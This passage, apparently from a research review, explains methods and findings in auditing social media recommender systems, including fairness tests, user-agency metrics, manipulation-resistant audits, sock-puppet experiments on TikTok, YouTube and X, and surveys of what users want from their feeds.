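(θ̃ − θ̃′)ᵀ I(θ̃) (θ̃ − θ̃′) ≥ (2/m) χ²ᵣ(1 − ε)

The left side is the squared difference between the two estimates, scaled by the Fisher information I, which measures how much information one item provides about θ. On the right, a chi-squared variable with r degrees of freedom falls below χ²ᵣ(1 − ε) with probability 1 − ε. The auditor chooses ε, the highest acceptable chance of failing a platform that treats both users alike. For a share p, the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)), and with ε at 5% the chi-squared value is 3.84.

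| Articles per feed | Right-leaning share, user 1 | Right-leaning share, user 2 | Left side | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 65% | 0.260 | 0.384 | Pass |
| 50 | 42% | 58% | 0.105 | 0.154 | Pass |
| 50 | 40% | 60% | 0.167 | 0.154 | Fail |
| 200 | 45% | 55% | 0.040 | 0.038 | Fail |

The tolerance shrinks as feeds get longer. A gap of 25 percentage points passes with 20 articles, while a gap of 10 points fails with 200. A pass on a short feed is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment, and a failure on a long one may reflect a difference too small to matter.

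The false-positive limit also applies to each pair of users separately. If an auditor tests 100 independent pairs, each with a 5% false-positive rate, a compliant platform has a 99% chance of failing at least once. Cen and Shah suggest the auditor could tolerate failures in a fixed share of pairs. A related procedure in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) instead compares each user's feed with a baseline feed and, with n inputs, caps each test's false-positive rate at 1/n. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) describes both kinds of comparison.

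Cen and Shah proved their guarantee for long feeds of independently drawn items and ran no experiments. Items in real feeds are not independent, because re-ranking spaces out similar posts. Cen and Shah also do not say how to construct the two hypothetical users, which may be the hardest part in practice. Changing a user's stated politics but not their reading history can produce an implausible person, while changing both makes it unclear which change affected the feed.

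Passing the audit also doesn't reveal what the platform maximises. Cen and Shah leave the platform's objective unspecified, so it could be viewing time, clicks or satisfaction. They also show that a platform can sometimes pass by making feeds more varied, without giving up any of its objective. Suppose each post has a slant score, and two 50-post feeds have average slants 0.6 apart. If the scores within each feed have a known standard deviation of 1, the tolerance is 0.39 and the platform fails. If the standard deviation is 2, the tolerance is 0.78 and the platform passes despite the same gap. Cen and Shah regard this as an advantage because the rule encourages platforms to show more diverse material. But a platform whose revenue depends only on the average slant would have no reason to change that average.

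Feeds may also differ because their users want different things. *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) proposed testing for envy instead. A system passes, however much its feeds differ, if no user would gain more than a small amount ε from receiving another user's recommendations. But the auditor has to show users items chosen for other people and measure how they respond, which requires the platform's cooperation.

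### How much control users have over their feeds

Platforms that offer feed controls imply that users can steer what they see. Sharma and colleagues developed ways to measure this user agency, starting from a causal graph of the feedback loop between recommendations and users' responses. In the graph, a user's recommendations depend on both the user's own history and other people's. To define an audit metric, the auditor specifies what to change, which outcome to observe and how to turn it into a number. For user agency, the auditor changes ratings and observes recommendations.

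Reachability measures how far users can influence their own recommendations. For one step ahead, Sharma and colleagues define the reachability of item j as:

max over f of E[P(Aₜ₊₁ = j | do(Oₜ = f(Aₜ)))]

Aₜ is what the system recommends at time t, Oₜ is the user's rating of it, and f is a strategy for choosing ratings. The "do" notation means that the auditor sets the rating instead of observing the user's choice. E averages over the recommendations the system might make. The result is the highest probability of being shown item j that any rating strategy could achieve. Future-k reachability extends this to k steps, with each rating affecting what the system recommends next. Past-k reachability keeps the last k recommendations as they were and measures how likely the system would be to recommend item j now if the user had rated them differently.

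Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a user who sees only cat videos. If rating those videos poorly in the past would have led to a more varied feed, the narrow feed reflects the user's own choices. If the user now starts watching dog videos and the feed still shows only cat videos, the user lacks control over future recommendations.

A second pair of metrics, past and future instability, measures how much another person's ratings can change a user's recommendations. The auditor looks for the ratings by that person that would most shift the user's recommendation probabilities, and records the size of the shift. A value of zero means the other person has no influence.

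To calculate any of the four metrics, an auditor has to search for the most effective ratings. An auditor with access to the model can calculate gradients, which show how each small change in a rating would change the outcome. An auditor with only black-box access can approximate a gradient by shifting the rating strategy slightly in two opposite directions and comparing the resulting probabilities.

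Sharma and colleagues tried both methods on the MovieLens-1M dataset, about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. They tested matrix factorisation, which represents each user and film as a short list of numbers, and a recurrent neural network, which uses the order of ratings. The black-box search raised the probability of reaching a chosen film, but by less than the gradient search. The two searches gave the same result for stability. Longer horizons gave users more influence over their own and other people's recommendations. Matrix factorisation had higher reachability than the recurrent network but was less stable.

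The effect of randomness is less clear. In the detailed results, some films became about a thousand times more likely to appear when recommendations were less random, while most gains were slight when recommendations were more random. The paper nevertheless concludes that more randomness increases reachability. Measuring gains as ratios may exaggerate some of them, since only a film with an initial probability of at most 0.1% can become a thousand times more likely to appear, and it may still be unlikely afterwards.

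These metrics would be much harder to apply to a commercial feed. Sharma and colleagues assume that the auditor can intervene on the system and obtain recommendation probabilities, whereas an outsider sees only individual recommendations. Estimating a probability of 0.1% with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 recommendations. Measuring past reachability also requires rebuilding the system with an edited history, which only the company can do. Outsiders could more realistically measure future reachability by having automated accounts follow different rating strategies and recording the results. This would give a lower bound on reachability, since an untried strategy might have worked better.

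### When a company can anticipate the audit

All these tests assume that the auditor is treated like an ordinary user, which can fail in practice. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements in its public ad library, and removed the scam advertisements those searches found. The regulators would then have seen a smaller share of scams than there was among Meta's advertisements overall. Company explanations do not solve this problem. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves that users cannot rely on a single explanation from a remote service, and that it is hard to find the inconsistencies that could expose a false one.

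An audit's estimate may also stop being accurate afterwards, even if the company answered honestly. Yan and Zhang note that a random sample of roughly 1/ε² answers can estimate a property of a model to within ε, but the company can later switch to any other model that agrees with the answers already given. They call an estimate manipulation-proof if it would remain accurate for every such model. In one of their examples, random sampling accurately estimates the gap between two groups, yet the gap could later change by up to 50 percentage points without contradicting any recorded answer.

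Choosing questions strategically helps only when the auditor knows enough about the kind of model in use. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a model is flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions protects against manipulation better than random sampling, because one answer reveals nothing about how the model would respond to other questions. In experiments on standard models for tabular data, more flexible models were also harder to audit robustly. Godinot and colleagues argue that regulators need more than black-box access. The proofs concern yes-or-no classifiers, but large feed-ranking models are also highly flexible, so the problem probably applies to them.

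Auditors can regain some protection by keeping information from the company. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) found that an auditor who knows the correct answers can limit manipulation. It also found that auditors must not rely on public datasets for those answers, because the company can consult them too. The 2026 protocol by Godinot and colleagues instead hides the real audit questions in a larger set. The company has to answer the whole set without learning which answers count, so it would have to falsify many more of them to be confident of passing.

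The auditor can also include questions whose true answers are known from an independent source. If the company alters a share a of its answers and there are k such checks, each with probability q of going unrecognised, the chance of catching at least one alteration is:

1 − (1 − qa)ᵏ

If the company alters 5% of answers and recognises none of the checks, 10 checks have a 40% chance of detecting the manipulation and 50 checks have a 92% chance. If it recognises half of the checks, the chance with 50 falls to 72%.

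Similar arithmetic explains the value of random timing. Suppose a company runs a different ranking on half of all days. If each inspection can recognise that ranking, five inspections on randomly chosen days would catch it at least once 97% of the time, whereas an inspection announced in advance might never catch it. Random timing doesn't help if the company can identify the auditor's accounts as soon as they connect. Cryptographic proofs about the ranking are another possible safeguard, but they need the company's participation.

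An auditor can compare the data it receives with what real users see, even when the company expects the audit. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) describes studies that compared TikTok's official API with its public interface during European elections, and Meta's advertising API with what users could observe. Both found discrepancies that the APIs alone would not have revealed. A discrepancy may come from a delay, a software fault or deception, but in each case the API is an unreliable record of what people saw. The comparison works only if the company does not also alter the public interface for the auditor, so screens captured by many ordinary users are safer evidence than those captured by the auditor's own accounts.

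## Experiments with automated accounts

In a sock-puppet audit, the auditor can change one signal at a time and see how the feed changes. Suppose two groups of accounts behave identically, except that one group lingers on cooking videos. If cooking videos then fill that group's feeds and not the other's, the lingering caused the difference.

### Running the experiment

The auditor creates new accounts that look alike to the platform, with the same country, declared age, device type and sign-up date. The auditor randomly assigns half of them to watch every cooking video to the end and the other half to skip cooking videos. All the accounts treat other videos the same way and run at the same hours, because the available videos keep changing.

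Because an account's past also affects its later feed, *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each automated account only once. Other audits match accounts in pairs. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), which examined advertising on TikTok, paired accounts for users aged 16 or 17 with those for users aged 20 or 21.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, copied an account's viewing history to new accounts. They recorded the messages that the TikTok app sends about each video a user watches, then replayed those messages from the new accounts. In a trial, TikTok offered four such clones about the same share of cooking videos as the original account, and a considerably larger share than it offered three accounts with no history.

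Auditors run twins, accounts with exactly the same instructions, to measure how much feeds differ by chance or because of the platform's own A/B tests. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) ran at least eight synchronised crawls for each setting they tested. They counted a setting as having an effect only if changing it made feeds differ more than twins' feeds did.

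Finally, the auditor labels what appeared and compares the groups. Large audits now use a language model for the labelling and check a sample by hand. In Kaplan and colleagues' check, about 97% of the videos the model labelled as cooking were about cooking, but it missed about 21% of the cooking videos. If such errors are equally common in every group, they tend to shrink a real difference and do not create a false one.

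### How many accounts an audit needs

Suppose cooking videos make up 10% of the feed in one group, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 12% in the other. If every video were an independent observation, the number needed in each group would be:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the usual 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is 7.85 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,840 videos per group.

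Videos from one account are not independent, however, because an account that has received several cooking videos is likely to receive more. Statisticians describe this dependence with a within-account correlation ρ and multiply the sample size by a design effect of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of videos recorded per account. If m is 100 and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, and the auditor needs about 22,800 videos per group, from about 230 accounts.

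| Videos recorded per account (ρ = 0.05) | Design effect | Accounts per group | Videos per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.95 | 375 | 7,500 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 229 | 22,900 |
| 1,000 | 50.95 | 196 | 196,000 |

Scrolling longer on each account does little to reduce the number of accounts needed. Recording 1,000 videos per account instead of 100 saves only 33 accounts per group, and each group needs at least about 190 however long the accounts scroll. Large effects take far fewer accounts to detect. A rise from 10% to 20%, for example, takes about 12 per group at 100 videos per account. The auditor has to estimate ρ from the twins because it depends on the platform and the kind of content.

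### How TikTok responds to watching, skipping and "Not Interested"

Kaplan and colleagues used TikTok's mobile app, whereas most earlier audits had used its website. Their accounts searched for a topic and watched 25 videos from the results. They then scrolled through 200 videos on the For You page, TikTok's main feed, watching only those on the topic. Cooking videos reached 44.5% of the feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. Sports betting also reached 44.5% and fitness 38%, each compared with 1.5%.

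The researchers then cloned a cooking account six times to test ways of undoing this. Two clones kept watching cooking videos, and 30.5% of their next 200 videos were about cooking. Two others skipped cooking videos, and their share was 16%. The last two watched each cooking video and then pressed "Not Interested", which TikTok places in the share menu or behind a long press. Their share was 4.75%, not significantly different from that of accounts with no cooking history.

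Kaplan and colleagues treat the 400 videos from each pair of accounts as independent in their significance tests. If the correlation between videos from the same account (ρ) were 0.05, the design effect for 200 videos per account would be almost 11. The difference between watching and pressing the button would still be significant, but the difference between watching and skipping would not. The clones in the earlier trial were similar, which suggests that ρ may be smaller, but two accounts per condition are too few to estimate it.

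The repeated runs are better evidence. The researchers ran five comparisons of skipping and pressing the button for each of the three topics, with new accounts each time. Pressing the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs, and the other five showed no significant difference. If the two signals worked equally well, ten significant differences would all be in the same direction only about once in 500 times.

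In the last phase, some of the accounts went back to watching the topic. In 11 of 15 runs, an account that had previously skipped the topic got significantly more of it than an account that kept skipping. The same happened in 5 of 15 runs for accounts that had used "Not Interested". Kaplan and colleagues call the return a relapse. Each comparison involves only two accounts, so noise could explain some of the differences. The returning accounts also watched every on-topic video they were shown, which is more than ceasing to object. A user whose interest had really revived would welcome the same response.

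The best-known earlier test, reported by the Wall Street Journal in July 2021, had more alarming results. It used TikTok bots, each with its own interests. One posed as a 24-year-old from Kentucky and watched videos with tags such as "sad" or "depression" twice and all others once. *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets* (Aarne, 2022), a Finnish master's thesis that attempted to repeat the experiment, reports that after 224 videos and 36 minutes, 93% of what the Journal's bot saw was about depression. The Journal did not publish a detailed list of its experiments and results, so others cannot tell how typical this bot was.

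Aarne's own bot experiments in late 2021 showed little or no personalisation. Bots interested in politics, school or frisbee golf were not shown clearly more videos on these subjects than bots with no interests. Two further bots were meant to test whether TikTok gives more weight to likes or to viewing time. One liked cooking videos and watched cleaning videos twice, and the other did the reverse. Neither feed adapted noticeably to either signal, so the comparison was inconclusive.

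Aarne suggests that TikTok had changed its system in response to the Journal. The company did announce in December 2021 that it was diversifying recommendations on subjects including sadness and extreme dieting. But Aarne directly repeated the depression test only once, through a server in Atlanta and without logging in, because TikTok required an American phone number. The bot saw two depression videos in almost six hours, the first after about 700 videos. A change at TikTok could explain this, but so could the lack of an account. The other bots mostly browsed from Finland, where TikTok had less local material to recommend, and often ran for hours without a break. Whatever the cause, Aarne's result no longer describes TikTok, given how quickly Kaplan and colleagues' feeds filled with a chosen topic.

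### Accounts steered by language models

Aarne's bots used tags and keywords to identify content that matched their interests. Several newer audits use a language model to predict how a person with given views would react to each post. This lets an auditor simulate a user's opinions as well as their interests, for example by having an account watch videos that defend vaccines and skip videos that attack them.

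For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 automated accounts through American servers, 64 in September 2025 and four in January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 classified each video using its description and a transcript of its audio. If a video matched the account's subject and stance, the account watched it in full, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, the account skipped it. TikTok showed the accounts more than 80,000 different videos.

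TikTok personalised feeds much more strongly for cooking, the neutral comparison subject, than for flat-earth theories, vaccination or climate change. For climate change and vaccines, recommendations tended to move towards neutral material. TikTok kept recommending American politics, however, and those feeds drifted towards videos opposing right-wing politics. Studies of TikTok around the 2024 presidential election had mostly reported a push to the right. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may explain the change in direction. If opponents of the government were posting more, or drawing more engagement, an unchanged ranking rule could produce the drift. The accounts recorded only what TikTok recommended, so they could not measure what else was available.

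Other short-video audits have also found that recommendations move away from contested subjects. Pecher and colleagues describe a large study of YouTube Shorts, covering the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's presidential election, in which the recommendations quickly shifted to entertainment and other non-political topics.

The largest of these audits, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from US election day, 5 November 2024. The researchers wrote 14 personas based on American census data and a survey-based classification of political views, and gave each persona 80 accounts. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. They scheduled four daily sessions per account on X's algorithmic For You feed and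 four on the newest-first Following feed, which served as the baseline.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Share of For You feed (calculated) | Relative change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% | +9.1% to +19.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% |
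| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% |

The effects differed greatly between personas, which the averages don't show. Left-leaning accounts saw 80% more toxic posts in the For You feed than in their Following feed, while right-leaning accounts saw no significant difference in toxicity. Both groups saw over 20% more right-leaning posts in the For You feed. Right-leaning accounts also saw 17% fewer left-leaning posts there, but the change for left-leaning accounts was not significant.

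These results are good evidence of what the accounts saw in November 2024, but weaker evidence of how X ranks posts. Only the For You feed draws on posts from accounts a user does not follow, so comparing it with the Following feed cannot separate the effects of retrieval from those of ranking. Right-leaning posts may also have attracted unusual engagement in the weeks after Donald Trump's victory. The data predate both the system X described in January 2026 and the models Musk announced in October 2026.

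Morosini and colleagues also tested whether X treats people differently by age, gender or location. This is difficult with human volunteers, because older and younger people also behave differently. The researchers gave the language model the same instructions for all 80 accounts of a persona. Twenty accounts had a profile that matched the persona, and three other groups of 20 each had one feature altered: the birth date, a display name suggesting gender, or the location of the internet address. Any average difference beyond chance between an altered group's feeds and the matching group's would come from the altered feature and its effects.

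Averaged across all personas, only two of 18 effects were significant at the 5% level, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Joint tests also indicated that some effects were real. The same profile change apparently increased one kind of content for some personas and reduced it for others. Each group had only 20 accounts, so Morosini and colleagues present the persona-level analysis as exploratory, and the result for any particular persona is too uncertain to rely on.

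Language models make bots more flexible but do not guarantee that they act like people. Morosini and colleagues instructed the model to take at least one active step every five posts, so that X would have enough data to learn from. Narayanan estimates that real users engage far less often. Morosini and colleagues argue that their tests of age, gender and location only require bots to behave consistently, and realistically enough to trigger personalisation. Their estimate of the size of the amplification is less reliable, because the model's own tendencies helped shape both feeds.

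### Separating the recommender from the user

A bot that always accepts the next recommendation shows where the recommender leads. Haroon and colleagues ran about 100,000 automated accounts on YouTube, trained on partisan viewing histories, and reported that the recommendations matched the accounts' politics and became increasingly biased and radical. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, in *Auditing the audits*, object that these accounts followed recommendations blindly, unlike real users.

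Assumptions about how users choose content can reverse a result. Chandio and colleagues describe a 2023 simulation by Ribeiro and colleagues in which users who blindly followed the next suggestion saw more and more niche content. When the simulated users instead chose what they valued, the recommender reduced their exposure to niche content.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues used counterfactual bots, which start from a real person's recorded viewing history. One bot then watches what the person actually watched next, while others choose from the recommendations by a fixed rule. Suppose the person's next 100 videos include 20 partisan ones, while a bot that follows the recommendations gets 12. The person's own choices would then account for the other 8. If the bot got 30, the recommender would be offering more partisan material than the person wanted to watch.

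Bouchaud and Ramaciotti summarise this and other work on real browsing records as showing that YouTube's recommender is not the main driver of attention to ideologically extreme content. This is compatible with Haroon and colleagues' finding that partisan viewers get partisan recommendations, because a recommender can match a person's politics and still supply less partisan material than the person seeks out through searches, subscriptions and links from other sites.

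### How audit settings change the verdict

Auditors of a real platform can't check their results against the true ranking rule, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti built a simulated version of Twitter whose rule they knew. They trained models on feeds that volunteers had donated to predict likes and retweets. They then assembled feeds for 6,363 French accounts over 15 days, once in newest-first order and once ranked by the sum of the predicted probabilities of a like and a retweet.

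One measure was the median age of the posts a user sees. Although the ranking rule stayed the same, its apparent effect depended heavily on how many accounts each user followed and how far they scrolled.

| Setting | Median age, newest first | Median age, ranked by engagement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users follow 10 to 100 accounts | 166 minutes | 287 minutes | 1.7 |
| Users follow a realistic number of accounts | 47 minutes | 271 minutes | 5.8 |
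| Sessions of 10 posts | 25 minutes | 269 minutes | 10.8 |
| Sessions of 50 posts | 67 minutes | 271 minutes | 4.1 |

Most of the variation comes from the baseline feed. An account that follows few people soon runs out of recent posts, so even its newest-first feed contains old ones and the ranking seems to change little. About three quarters of Twitter users followed more than 150 accounts, but one earlier audit used bots that followed fewer than 60. Short sessions make the ranking seem to change more, because the first ten posts in a newest-first feed are very recent.

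In the simulation, ranking by engagement amplified right-wing members of parliament more than left-wing ones across all users, although the rule contained no preference for any party. Posts from far-right members appeared about 70% more often than in newest-first order. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti separated users by their politics, the ranking mostly favoured politicians whom each group already agreed with. Far-left users were an exception, since they also saw more of some far-right politicians who shared their hostility to elites. An auditor who saw only the overall figure might have concluded that the company favoured the right. The simulation left out posts from strangers and did not let the models learn from users' reactions, so its percentages do not apply to X.

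Chandio and colleagues tested audit settings on YouTube. Their bots watched 32 training videos, opened a starting video and then followed recommendations for ten steps. The starting video affected the recommendations more than the 32 training videos did. After training on obscure videos, bots that started from a popular video received recommendations averaging 4.9 million views, compared with 1.7 million for bots that started from an obscure one. The recommendations' average views also fell from 13.7 million at the first step to 6.0 million at the tenth, so an auditor who stops early will probably describe YouTube as more mainstream than one who continues would.

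Other settings made no detectable difference. Logged-in bots got similar recommendations to bots that YouTube could recognise only by browser cookies, and how much of each training video a bot watched (10%, 25%, 50% or all) did not seem to matter. These results come from as few as four sets of recommendations per setting, so sizeable effects are still possible. When the researchers compared watching 50% and 25%, the confidence interval for the effect on average views ran from −3.5 million to +1.5 million.

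Audits of YouTube have contradicted each other. Haroon and colleagues reported a pull towards increasingly radical content, while Ibrahim and colleagues concluded in 2023 that YouTube leaned left in the United States. The two audits differed in how they maintained accounts, how much of each video they watched and which videos they started from. Chandio and colleagues suggest that such differences help to explain the conflicting results. Their experiments support the starting video as a possible cause, but they found no effect of watching less of each video. They did not rerun either audit with the other's settings, which would test the explanation directly.

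### Signals without satisfaction

Automated accounts are good for showing which signals a feed responds to and, with enough accounts, how strongly. They are much less useful for studying users' welfare, because a bot has no preferences for the feed to satisfy or frustrate. A bot that watches every cooking video to the end could represent someone who enjoys them or someone acting on impulse, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and TikTok would receive the same signals in both cases.

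Some TikTok users say that the "Not Interested" button does not work, and Kaplan and colleagues point out that the experiment does not prove them wrong. The share of betting videos fell sharply, from 30.5% to 4.75%, but someone trying to stop gambling may consider one betting video in every twenty a failure.

Changes made in response to an alarming result can also harm users in ways that bot experiments do not measure. Aarne argues that if TikTok diversified its feeds after the Journal's report, it probably made them worse for people with unusual but harmless interests. The depression bot was programmed to show interest only in depressive videos, and a real person with that single interest might respond to a more varied feed by following depressive accounts directly. Researchers would have to ask the people who use the feed whether such a change helped them.

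## Studies of real users' feeds and what users say they want

Several research groups have collected real users' feeds and asked the users about the posts. This approach addresses a common criticism, noted in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), that automated audits do not control for users' own behaviour.

The most detailed study of this kind is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an audit of Twitter by Smitha Milli and colleagues. They collected the data in February 2023, five months before Twitter became X, and published the final version in 2025. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which limited their freedom to pick a favourable analysis after seeing the results.

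### Asking users about their own tweets

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American adults through CloudResearch Connect, a website for paid online tasks. Participants had to use Twitter at least a few times a week and follow at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked feed and covered the feed with an overlay so they couldn't read the tweets early. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's API to fetch the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. This list, ordered newest first, was the baseline feed.

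Participants then rated the tweets from both lists in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also judged which way the tweet leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it changed their opinion of people on the left and right. For every tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it on Twitter. The researchers scored a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1.

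People could take part once in each of four waves, and the final data contain 1,730 completed surveys. The estimated effect of Twitter's ranking on any answer is:

effect = (1/n) × Σ (Rᵤ − Cᵤ)

Rᵤ is participant u's average answer for ranked tweets, Cᵤ is their average for newest-first tweets, and n is the number of participants. Each person counts once, however many surveys they completed. Because the same person rates both lists, a habit of giving high or low ratings cancels out. Milli and colleagues then divided the effect by the standard deviation (SD) of Cᵤ to compare answers given on different scales.

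| Outcome | Newest first | Ranked by Twitter | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Share of tweets hostile to the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
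| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only (−1 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

All these effects are statistically significant. Ranked tweets also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD. The researchers checked the readers' judgements by labelling the tweets with OpenAI's GPT-4, and its labels also showed that the ranking favoured angrier, more partisan and more hostile tweets.

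The SD figures measure effects against the spread of participants' averages, which vary less than individual tweets do, so the effects look larger. The increase in expressed anger is 0.19 points on a five-step scale. This is 0.47 SD by that measure, but about 0.21 SD against the spread of individual tweets, which can be calculated from the published distribution of answers.

Users wanted 65% of the ranked tweets and 63% of the newest-first ones, and rejected about 13% of each. Among political tweets, they rejected 22% of the ranked ones and 16% of the newest-first ones. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the newest-first one, but the survey found that ranking was only slightly better overall and was worse for political tweets.

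Milli and colleagues attribute the results to a ranking that optimises engagement, but the two feeds also differed in other ways. Accounts that participants followed wrote 57% of the ranked tweets and 69% of the newest-first ones, so part of the effect may come from which tweets Twitter retrieved from accounts they didn't follow. Elon Musk, who then owned the company, wrote 1,387 of the tweets in the ranked lists, roughly one in twelve, compared with 151 in the newest-first lists. The news site Platformer reported during the study that Twitter had added code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was right, some of the measured effect came from a rule that favoured his account.

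### A feed built from the answers

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranks by stated preference. For each survey, they pooled the tweets from both lists and kept the ten with the highest scores on the last question, breaking ties at random. Compared with the newest-first feed, this feed raised expressed anger by 0.11 SD, whereas Twitter's ranking raised it by 0.47. It raised hostility to the other side by about 0.05 SD, compared with 0.24 for Twitter's ranking, and readers' happiness by 0.44 SD, compared with 0.12. Participants wanted these tweets much more, but that result was guaranteed because the simulation used their answers to select the tweets.

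The calmer feed had a drawback. It was less partisan than Twitter's almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also cut attacks on the reader's own side but left attacks on the other side at about the same level. Twitter's ranking, by contrast, had doubled the share of right-leaning tweets among the political tweets that left-leaning users saw, from 8% to 16%. For right-leaning users, the share of left-leaning tweets was 21% in both feeds.

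This trade-off may depend on the small pool. The two lists shared 2.35 tweets on average, leaving about 18 different ones to choose from, and Twitter had already selected about half of those for engagement. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), X's 2025 code gathers some 1,700 candidates for each feed. A pool that large might contain civil tweets from opponents that users would welcome.

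The three-point answers also left many tweets tied. Participants said yes to almost two thirds of the tweets, so a typical pool held about 11 wanted tweets for ten places, and the one left out was chosen at random. When Milli and colleagues instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, expressed anger fell slightly below its level in the newest-first feed, and users did not see more from their own side. This small change to the rule therefore removed most of the drawback, at least in this simulation.

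The audit has other limits. It recorded feeds at one moment, so it could not show how creators adapt to a ranking, or whether the small shifts in readers' political feelings lasted. Participants were younger than American Twitter users in a large 2020 election survey (53% under 35, compared with 33%) and more often Democrats (56% compared with 43%). They also had to be willing to install an extension for pay. Twitter's ranking also influences the newest-first feed, because people often follow accounts that the ranking showed them earlier.

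### Comparing feeds with what followed accounts post

Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, used an extension to record the tweets that appeared on volunteers' desktop screens during normal use. This captures how far people scroll, which a list of the top ten tweets does not. The main analysis covers 463 volunteers in March and early April 2023. They had heard of the project through newspapers, radio or advertisements, and in return for taking part they received a report on the political diversity of their feed.

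The baseline was everything that a participant's followed accounts had posted over about the same weeks, as far as the researchers could collect it. For any group of tweets, amplification is:

a = (share of displayed tweets / share of published tweets − 1) × 100%

If small accounts write 10% of the published tweets and 15% of the displayed ones, their amplification is 50%. The calculation leaves out strangers' tweets because they have no natural baseline. This avoids one weakness of the audit by Milli and colleagues, but it excludes about 37% of what participants saw.

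Bouchaud and colleagues found that Twitter amplified toxic tweets (insults, threats and obscenities) by 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% to 61%. Since only 2.2% of published tweets were toxic, this amounts to about one extra toxic tweet per hundred. Toxic tweets drew more than twice as many likes and replies per view as others, which is consistent with a ranking optimised for engagement. Accounts with fewer than 576 followers appeared about twice as often as expected from how much they tweeted, so amplification was not limited to celebrities.

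Left-leaning participants saw about 21% more from accounts that shared their views than those accounts' output would predict. The 33 centre-right participants saw 24% less from like-minded accounts and considerably more from accounts further right. The grouping relied partly on whom participants followed. Morosini and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis can be circular, because platforms personalise feeds using the same behaviour that researchers use to infer a person's politics.

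Bouchaud and colleagues did not ask participants which tweets they wanted, so we can't tell from the recordings whether someone on the centre-right enjoyed or resented the tweets from further right. Both audits found that Twitter's ranking in early 2023 favoured hostile material, but only Milli and colleagues measured whether users minded.

In a more recent audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared X feeds with users' general values. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and used an extension to collect their For You and Following feeds. Participants described their values using a standard list of 19, including tradition, caring and personal security, and a language model labelled the values expressed in each post. The researchers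 then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed.

The researchers compared rankings of the 19 values using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. Participants' own values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from the accounts they followed. The correlation with the values that X amplified was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a second sample, the correlation with amplified values was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

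A possible explanation is that people reply to posts they object to. The values in posts that participants liked or reposted matched their own fairly well (correlations of 0.22 to 0.41). For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A system that treats angry replies as interest would show users more posts they object to.

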